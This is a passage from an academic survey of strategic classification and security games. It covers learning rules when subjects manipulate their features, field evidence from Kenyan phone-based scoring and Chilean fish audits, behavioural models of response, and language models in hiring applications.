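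Gradient descent can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best rule, so Dong and colleagues look for conditions under which the learner's loss is convex. A subject's cost must depend only on the change they make, be convex, and be multiplied by a fixed factor greater than two when the change doubles. Squared distance meets these conditions. If a change $v$ costs $c\lVert v\rVert^2$ and subjects maximize their score from a classifier with weights $w$ minus this cost, each raises their score by $\lVert w\rVert^2/2c$, which is a convex function of the weights.

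The proof also needs the assumption that only unqualified subjects respond. Unqualified subjects who raise their scores increase the learner's loss, which keeps it convex, but qualified subjects who raise theirs reduce the loss and can make it non-convex. Dong and colleagues give a better reason for the assumption than convexity, arguing that a spam filter should not rely on honest senders to disguise their mail. The assumption suits a spam filter, but not a lender whose best threshold works only because qualified applicants raise their scores.

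When a subject responds strategically, the learner observes only the loss for that round. An honest subject's features don't depend on the rule, so the learner can calculate exactly how a different rule would have changed the loss. The bound on total regret therefore improves as the share of honest subjects rises. After $T$ rounds, it grows like $T^{3/4}$ if every subject is strategic and like $\sqrt{T}$ if none is. For 10,000 rounds, this gives 1,000 and 100 respectively, before constant factors.

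### Why low regret of one kind can mean high regret of the other

A threshold of 0.75 has no regret of either kind, but Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020) prove in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* that it is sometimes impossible for a learner to do well on both measures. In their example, an operator has only two filters, $h$ and $h'$, and senders can alter their messages slightly. The table shows the expected error of each filter on the messages that senders write for each filter.

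| | Judged by $h$ | Judged by $h'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Messages written for $h$ | 20% | 5% |
| Messages written for $h'$ | 90% | 25% |

Once senders have responded to the filter in use, $h$ misclassifies 20% of messages and $h'$ misclassifies 25%, so an operator who wants low Stackelberg regret has to use $h$ almost all the time. But $h'$ would have misclassified only 5% of the messages that senders write for $h$, so over 1,000 messages this operator's ordinary regret is about 150. An operator who always uses $h'$ has no ordinary regret, since $h$ would have misclassified 90% of the same messages, but has a Stackelberg regret of about 50. Each use of $h$ adds 0.15 to ordinary regret and each use of $h'$ adds 0.05 to Stackelberg regret, so no mixture keeps both low.

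The 90% comes mostly from legitimate mail. Three quarters of all messages are legitimate but lie just on the wrong side of $h$, so their senders make a small change to get past it. They don't need to when the filter is $h'$.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common, and the operator in this case has unusually little choice. Still, it is a good reason not to expect a standard online learning algorithm, which guarantees low ordinary regret, to handle strategic subjects well.

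Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm, GRINDER, for subjects who can change their features only up to a known distance. Suppose applicants can move their scores by at most 0.05, and one presents 0.70. Her original score must be between 0.65 and 0.75, so she would present a score between 0.60 and 0.80 whatever the threshold. The lender can therefore work out, without trying other thresholds, that she would be accepted at any threshold up to 0.60 and refused at any above 0.80. Only the thresholds in between remain uncertain. GRINDER uses such deductions to narrow its search, and its Stackelberg regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ in favourable cases. With the original reach of 0.25, the lender could deduce very little, because the uncertain range would extend from 0.20 to 1.

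### Updating slowly to lead, or quickly to follow

All these learners assume that subjects respond to a new rule at once, but real applicants may take months. If the lender raised its threshold from 0.625 to 0.630 and counted errors before anyone had reacted, it would find an error rate of 13% and return to 0.625, even though the rate would have fallen to 12% once applicants responded.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the relative speed of updates decides who leads. A decision maker that rarely changes its rule gives subjects time to adapt to each version, so it leads and they follow. If it retrains faster than subjects can adapt, the subjects lead. For example, if spammers rewrite their messages once a week and the filter retrains every few hours, beating the current filter helps them only until it retrains, so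 they have to choose messages that will do well against a filter trained on those messages.

Zrnic and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed ride-hailing drivers logging off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares. The drivers then logged back on.

A decision maker might be expected to prefer leading, but in some problems both sides do better when the subjects lead. Suppose a person's quality equals a feature $x$ plus noise, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The decision maker predicts quality as $\theta x$. Everybody wants a high prediction and can raise their feature by up to 2. If they all raise it by $\mu$, the decision maker's loss, apart from the unavoidable noise, is

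$$\tfrac12\left[(1-\theta)^2 + \theta^2\mu^2\right],$$

and its best reply is $\theta = 1/(1+\mu^2)$.

| Who leads | Rise in the feature | Weight $\theta$ | Rise in the prediction | Decision maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Subjects | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Subjects who face a fixed weight raise their feature as far as they can, and the decision maker, expecting this, gives the feature little weight. If subjects lead, they know that a larger rise will reduce the weight. Their gain from a rise of $\mu$ is $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, which is greatest at $\mu = 1$, so they raise the feature only that far, and both sides benefit.

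This example depends on two assumptions. First, the decision maker's formula has no constant term. With one, the decision maker could subtract the same amount from everybody's prediction and cancel the rise completely, much as the lender does with a higher threshold. Second, the model treats all the subjects as a single player. One spammer among thousands has almost no effect on the next filter, so each would be tempted to make the full change and rely on others to hold back.

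Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression when only unqualified subjects alter their features. Whatever the data, neither side is worse off when the subjects lead. In simulations with a permitted change of 2, both sides gained from the subjects leading when 10% or 50% of subjects were qualified, but the order made no difference when 90% were. The order also made no difference when the permitted change was 1.

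### Learning where to patrol

Security researchers studied this kind of learning before it reached strategic classification. The patrol systems described earlier need estimates of what each target is worth to an attacker. In *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) asked how a leader could learn the best commitment without knowing the follower's payoffs. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014) presents a method that starts with no information about the attacker and learns only from the attacker's responses to different random patrols.

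The guard who divides his time between a terminal worth 2 and a car park worth 1 illustrates the method. The best plan puts him at the terminal two thirds of the time, but the defender has to find this fraction without knowing the attacker's values. When the defender tries one half, the attacker chooses the terminal, so the terminal needs more cover. When the defender tries three quarters, the attacker chooses the car park, so the terminal needs less. Two more trials, at 0.625 and 0.6875, show that the answer lies between those values, and each further trial halves the range.

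Every trial here is an attack, which makes the method more suitable for poachers who return every week than for bombers.

Earlier methods identified the patrol plans that would lead the attacker to choose each target, then found the best plan within each of these regions. The method in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) needs a number of trials that grows with the cube of the number of targets. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to roughly linear growth when an approximate answer is enough, so for a hundred targets the growth factor falls from a million to a hundred.

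The CLINCH algorithm achieves this with one search instead of a hundred. Among plans that waste no cover on targets nobody would attack, the best for the defender is also the one that leaves the attacker worst off. An attack therefore sets a lower limit on how much the best plan covers the attacked target. If guards cover that target 30% of the time, the best plan covers it at least 30% of the time. CLINCH raises these limits until they nearly determine the best plan.

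Stackelberg regret came from security research. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that Maria-Florina Balcan and co-authors used an equivalent measure in 2015 for a defender who faces a series of different attackers without knowing which will come next. The mathematics was harder to transfer than the measure, because a patrol has a limited list of targets, while a classifier faces subjects who can change their features by any amount.

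### Subjects who plan ahead

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can mislead it. When the guard is at the terminal half the time, an attack there is worth 1 to the attacker and an attack on the car park only 0.5. If the attacker chooses the car park anyway, the defender concludes that the terminal has too much cover and next guards it only a quarter of the time, which makes an attack there worth 1.5. If the attacker had chosen the terminal first, the defender would have guarded it three quarters of the time, and the attacker could then have gained at most 0.75. By deceiving the defender, the attacker loses 0.5 in the first round and gains 0.75 in the second.

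Haghtalab and colleagues counter this by delaying the use of feedback. They assume that a subject values a payoff in the next round at a fraction $\gamma$ of the same payoff now, perhaps because the subject may not be around to collect it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the decision maker ignores each response for $D$ rounds, all the future gains from a deception are worth at most

$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

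With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 66 rounds, the discounted future gain from a misleading response is less than 0.01, so a rational subject will never choose an action that is worse by more than 0.01 in the current round. The decision maker can treat every response as nearly honest and use a learning method that tolerates small errors. If it doesn't know $\gamma$, it can run several copies of the patrol algorithm with different delays and compare their results.

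The effect of a nearly best response depends on the setting. If two targets are almost equally attractive, the attacker can switch between them while giving up very little, and the defender's payoff may change greatly. CLINCH has to allow for this. In Haghtalab and colleagues' model of strategic classification, a nearly best response changes the decision maker's loss only slightly, so the trial-and-error method that Dong and colleagues adapted still works. The delay slows learning only slightly. If subjects look ten times as far ahead, the bound on regret rises by a factor of about 1.8.

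The model concerns one long-lived opponent who knows the learning algorithm. Someone who applies for a single loan has no reason to sacrifice it to mislead the lender about later applicants, so a lender to the public can usually do without the delay. A broker who files thousands of applications a year is in much the same position as the attacker, and could sacrifice a few of them to lower the threshold.

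## How people and attackers respond in practice

The lender's threshold of 0.75 works because applicants know the rule, know what it takes to raise their scores, calculate exactly and ignore one another. Most experiments on strategic classification cannot show how far real people differ from these applicants, because the researchers computed the subjects' responses from a model with similar assumptions. Brückner and colleagues tested their filters on later mail from real senders, but nobody knows how much of the change in that mail was a response to filters.

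### An app that paid people to fool it

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report what they believe is the first field test of decision rules designed for strategic subjects. They ran it in Kenya, where many lenders judge applicants by how they use their phones. One fraudster there used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

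Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans. Instead they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, whose phones ran an app that recorded calls, texts, battery use and much else. In some weeks the app paid people regardless of what they did. In others it paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final weeks it offered up to 1,000 shillings if an algorithm predicted from a person's phone use that, for example, she had a high income or would do well on an intelligence test.

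The payments for single behaviours allowed the researchers to estimate manipulation costs, which other studies had assumed. In their model, changing a behaviour by $\Delta$ units costs $\tfrac12 c\,\Delta^2$. Someone who receives $\beta$ for each unit therefore does best with a change of

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

| Behaviour | Estimated cost $c$ | Predicted weekly rise for 1 cent per unit |
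|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.17 |

The order is plausible because texts are cheap and other people decide whether to call. People also changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula requires, although they seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

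### When people knew the rule and when they did not

Björkegren and colleagues then compared a standard rule, fitted to data from weeks without incentives, with a robust rule that allowed for the manipulation implied by the estimated costs. To predict income, for example, the standard rule took 0.395 cents off the payment for every text sent, while the robust rule took off only 0.107 cents because texts are easy to manipulate. Some participants were told only what the algorithm was meant to predict, while others saw the formula and could try it out on a calculator in the app.

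The table shows the typical error in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics the algorithms predicted. The error is the gap between what people received under the rule and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if nobody responds | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted, with the formula published | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Observed, with the formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
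| Observed, with the formula published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

With the formula published, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, though it could easily explain the difference for income alone. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule instead would have led to an error only 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. These estimates differ somewhat between versions of the paper. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gave 17% and 6%.

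People who did not know the formula were bad at guessing it. When it was hidden, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that lowered the payment, but when it was published, 75% went in the direction that raised it. Secrecy therefore protected both rules, even the robust one, whereas in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations it made a lender less accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that the Kenyan rules paid a little more for each additional call, so a participant who guessed slightly wrong did not lose everything, unlike a loan applicant who stops just short of a threshold.

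Even people who saw the formula exploited it much less than the model predicted. Publication added about $0.90 to the standard rule's error, compared with a predicted increase of about $4.10. The model did correctly predict which rule would hold up better.

The model's most useful element was the variation in people's skill at gaming the rule. The harm comes from skilled people whom the rule wrongly classifies as high earners. If everyone's calls rose by the same amount, the designer could correct for it by subtracting a constant from every payment. When the researchers removed unexplained differences in skill from the model, it predicted the rules' errors no better than assuming that nobody responds.

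The experiment probably overstates the robust rule's average advantage. In a later appendix, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) say they chose which characteristics to guess partly because the two rules differed on them, a criterion missing from their registered plan. The stakes were also only a few dollars a week, each rule used at most three features, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

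Few lenders could run such an experiment to learn their applicants' costs. Asking people is cheaper, so the researchers had 171 experts and online workers predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In a simulation, an income rule based on the implied costs still achieved about four fifths of the improvement achieved with the measured costs, but an intelligence rule based on them achieved no improvement.

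### Fish sellers who learned from inspections

Each Kenyan challenge lasted a week, which gave participants little time to get better at it. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied people who had longer to learn. In a randomised trial, they audited vendors who were selling fish illegally in Chile. Mystery shoppers visited the vendors daily, so the researchers could observe illegal sales that the audits missed.

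As the theory of random patrols would suggest, audits on a predictable schedule were less effective than unpredictable ones. Frequent audits were also less effective than infrequent ones, a result the theory would not predict. In a security game, an extra guard cannot hurt the defender, since the attacker already knows the plan and the defender could leave the guard idle. The fish sellers, however, did not know the plan at first. They learned more about how inspectors worked from every audit, and the shoppers saw them adopt new ways to avoid fines over time.

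According to the 2019 version of the study, by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, the frequent visits were meant to stop vendors from moving their illegal sales to other days or markets. Instead, those vendors learned faster and cheated more effectively. A campaign to inform consumers achieved two thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme. It was easier to run and almost as cost-effective, and the government chose to expand it. Because the campaign targeted demand for illegal fish, vendors had no inspection routine to learn.

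### Human attackers who choose imperfectly

Security researchers had reason to doubt perfect calculation too, and many of them replaced it with *quantal response*, under which people choose better options more often but not always. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea into game theory in 1995. In its usual form, an attacker who expects a payoff of $U_i$ from target $i$ attacks it with probability

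$$P_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches an exact best response.

In the example with one guard, a terminal worth 2 and a car park worth 1, the best plan against a perfect attacker put the guard at the terminal two thirds of the time, for an expected loss of 0.67. If the guard is there three quarters of the time instead, a perfect attacker always chooses the car park, and the expected loss rises to 0.75. But a quantal attacker with $\lambda = 1$ still chooses the terminal 44% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.64. The defender should therefore cover valuable targets more than would be best against a perfect attacker, because some attackers will try them even when they are the worse choice.

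Rong Yang and co-authors tested this in 2011 with an online game in which people chose which of eight gates to attack while three guards protected them. Plans designed for quantal attackers did better against these players than plans designed for perfect attackers. Thanh Nguyen and co-authors improved the predictions in 2013 by replacing the expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, with weights estimated from players' choices. The evidence is good that ordinary people choose this way when a small payment is at stake, but it is much weaker for groups that spend months planning an attack.

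### What evaluations of patrols could measure

In 2011 the US Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston with PROTECT, a system that uses quantal response. Eric Shieh and co-authors, who described the system the following year, compared patrol records from before and after the change and found that the old patrols had followed a weekly pattern that an observer could have learned. A Coast Guard team that played attackers judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent.

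These are reasonable checks on whether the schedule was unpredictable and whether professionals found it convincing. They cannot show how many attacks the patrols prevented, because attacks on ports, like those on airports, are too rare. An agency also can't easily leave some ports on the old schedule as a comparison, or publish everything it learns.

Poaching is common enough to provide better data. In a five-month field test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area, Shahrzad Gholami and co-authors sent rangers to areas where a model predicted either more or less poaching, and the rangers found more signs of poaching where the model predicted more. This tests how well the model predicts where poachers go. It is harder to establish whether patrols then reduce poaching, because finding fewer snares may mean that poachers have stopped or that they have moved.

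### Applicants who are slightly wrong

Quantal response has a counterpart in strategic classification. Meena Jagadeesan, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that assuming exact best responses makes a model's predictions brittle. The assumption implies sudden jumps that real data often do not show, such as the absence of scores between 0.5 and 0.75 in the lending example.

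The stable thresholds from 0.625 to 0.75 are also fragile, because none of them stays stable if even one applicant in a hundred never responds. A few people will then present scores between 0.5 and the threshold, and all of them will be qualified, so the lender could reduce its errors on the latest batch by lowering the threshold to 0.5. Jagadeesan and co-authors prove that stable rules disappear in this way whenever any share of subjects fails to respond strategically.

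Their alternative is *noisy response*, in which each subject misperceives the rule by a random amount and gives a best response to the rule they perceive. Suppose each applicant misjudges the lender's threshold by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error equally likely.

| Threshold | Error, exact responses | Error, noisy responses | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 11.25% | 0 |
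| 0.6 | 15% | 11.25% | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 11.25% | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 13.75% | 0.25 |

Half of the applicants now think the threshold is lower than it is, and those who raise their scores stop short. This helps the lender when the threshold is 0.5, because the applicants who stop short are unqualified, but hurts it at 0.75, because they are qualified. The previously perfect threshold is now worse than 0.5, which places no burden on qualified applicants. Jagadeesan and co-authors similarly find that the most accurate rule imposes a lower social burden when responses are noisy. Their experiments simulated the responses, so the amount of noise is still an assumption.

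Mistakes can also be systematic. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Raman Ebrahimi, Kristen Vaccaro and Parinaz Naghizadeh (2024) study people who misjudge how much each feature counts. Suppose a rule gives two features weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and both are equally hard to change ($c = 1$ in the Kenyan formula). Someone who knows the weights raises her score by 0.68. Someone who thinks they are 0.6 and 0.4 puts too much effort into the minor feature and raises her score by only 0.56. If she is unqualified, this mistake helps the decision maker, but it harms the decision maker if the rule relies on her reaching a higher threshold. Their user studies supported the claim that people have such biases.

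Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, draw on *prospect theory*, a psychological account of choice under risk. They assume that people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and exaggerate small probabilities. They distinguish two ways in which a rule designed for rational subjects can then fail:

- In *over-defence*, the rule guards against manipulation that never happens. If applicants feel each unit of cost twice as strongly as the lender assumes, they will raise their scores by at most 0.125, and the threshold of 0.75 refuses an eighth of all applicants wrongly.
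- In *under-defence*, people go further than a rational person would. If fear of refusal leads applicants to spend up to 1.2 on a loan worth 1, they can raise their scores by 0.30, and 5% of all applicants get loans they should not.

Loss aversion is part of the explanation for both failures, because an applicant may fear the expense or the refusal. A lender therefore cannot tell from the theory alone whether to raise or lower its threshold. Lv and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and existing data sets, but with responses that followed their behavioural model, so the tests cannot show which fear is stronger in real applicants.

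### Subjects who affect or copy one another

When many people manipulate their features, they can make each other worse off. If every parent buys five hundred books, for example, books will become more expensive, and widespread cheating may lead a university to audit applications. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds such effects to the standard model. Each subject's payoff falls by an amount that depends on how much everyone manipulates. The decision maker still moves first, but the subjects then play a game among themselves.

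Take two applicants who each gain 1 for every unit they add to their score, and let a rise of $\Delta$ cost $\Delta^2$. Either would choose a rise of 1/2 if the other did not matter. Now suppose each also loses $(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)^2$ through the stricter checks that their manipulation provokes. Applicant 1's payoff is

$$\Delta_1 - \Delta_1^2 - (\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)^2,$$

and in the Nash equilibrium both choose a rise of only 1/6. They would both do better at 1/10, but neither has a reason to hold back that far alone. Someone who never manipulates still bears part of the loss, so honest applicants pay for other people's gaming.

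Hossain and colleagues prove that the subjects' game has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium if manipulation costs grow with the square of the change, the two subjects in each pair harm each other equally, and the total harm is smooth and convex. The decision maker can then predict the outcome and learn a good rule from data. They present the work as a theoretical foundation and give no evidence on how strongly real applicants affect one another.

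People can also make gaming easier for others. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) found more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score". They also cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided eligibility for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. A model in which every household works out its own best response would miss the officials' role.

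Subjects who don't know the rule can also respond by copying others. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026), each subject looks for accepted people with similar features and tries to resemble them. Subjects' responses then depend on whom they know as well as on the rule. In the lending example, an applicant at 0.55 could reach the threshold of 0.75 at a cost of 0.80. If the only successful borrower she knows has a score of 0.85, matching him would cost 1.20, so she gives up.

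Lv and colleagues connect copying with *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people receive the same decision. They apply it to the features people present. Applied to original scores, it would rule out every threshold, since some applicants are always just above it and others just below. The threshold of 0.75 easily meets their version, because nobody presents a score between 0.5 and 0.75. But that gap exists only because qualified applicants took on the burden of raising their scores to cross it, so a rule can meet this standard while burdening them. These experiments, too, used simulated manipulation.

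### Applications written with language models

Language models have made one kind of manipulation much easier. Tailoring a cover letter to a job used to take an applicant hours, and a model can now do it in seconds. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. Before these tools spread, employers favoured applicants with well-tailored letters, which were a useful sign of ability. Afterwards the letters were a much weaker sign. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if letters carried no information at all, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Both figures come from an economic model fitted to real letters and hiring decisions.

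Easier manipulation can also increase the burden on qualified people. If the cost of raising a credit score fell from 4 to 2 per unit, the lender would have to raise its threshold from 0.75 to 1 to avoid errors. The social burden would double from 0.25 to 0.50, although each unit costs half as much. At a cost of 1 per unit, a perfect score would be worth it for practically anyone, and the lender could learn nothing from scores.

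Applicants may also have unequal access to good models. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Lee Cohen and co-authors (2025) suggest that an employer run every résumé through a language model and consider both versions. Applicants who have already used a good model gain little from the second rewrite, while those who have not can catch up. The researchers tested this on real résumés with an open-source screening tool, but they produced the rewritten versions themselves.

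When an employer uses a language model to judge résumés, applicants have a new weakness to exploit. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, 2025) found that models tend to prefer résumés they wrote. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. An applicant could therefore gain an advantage by knowing only which model the employer uses.
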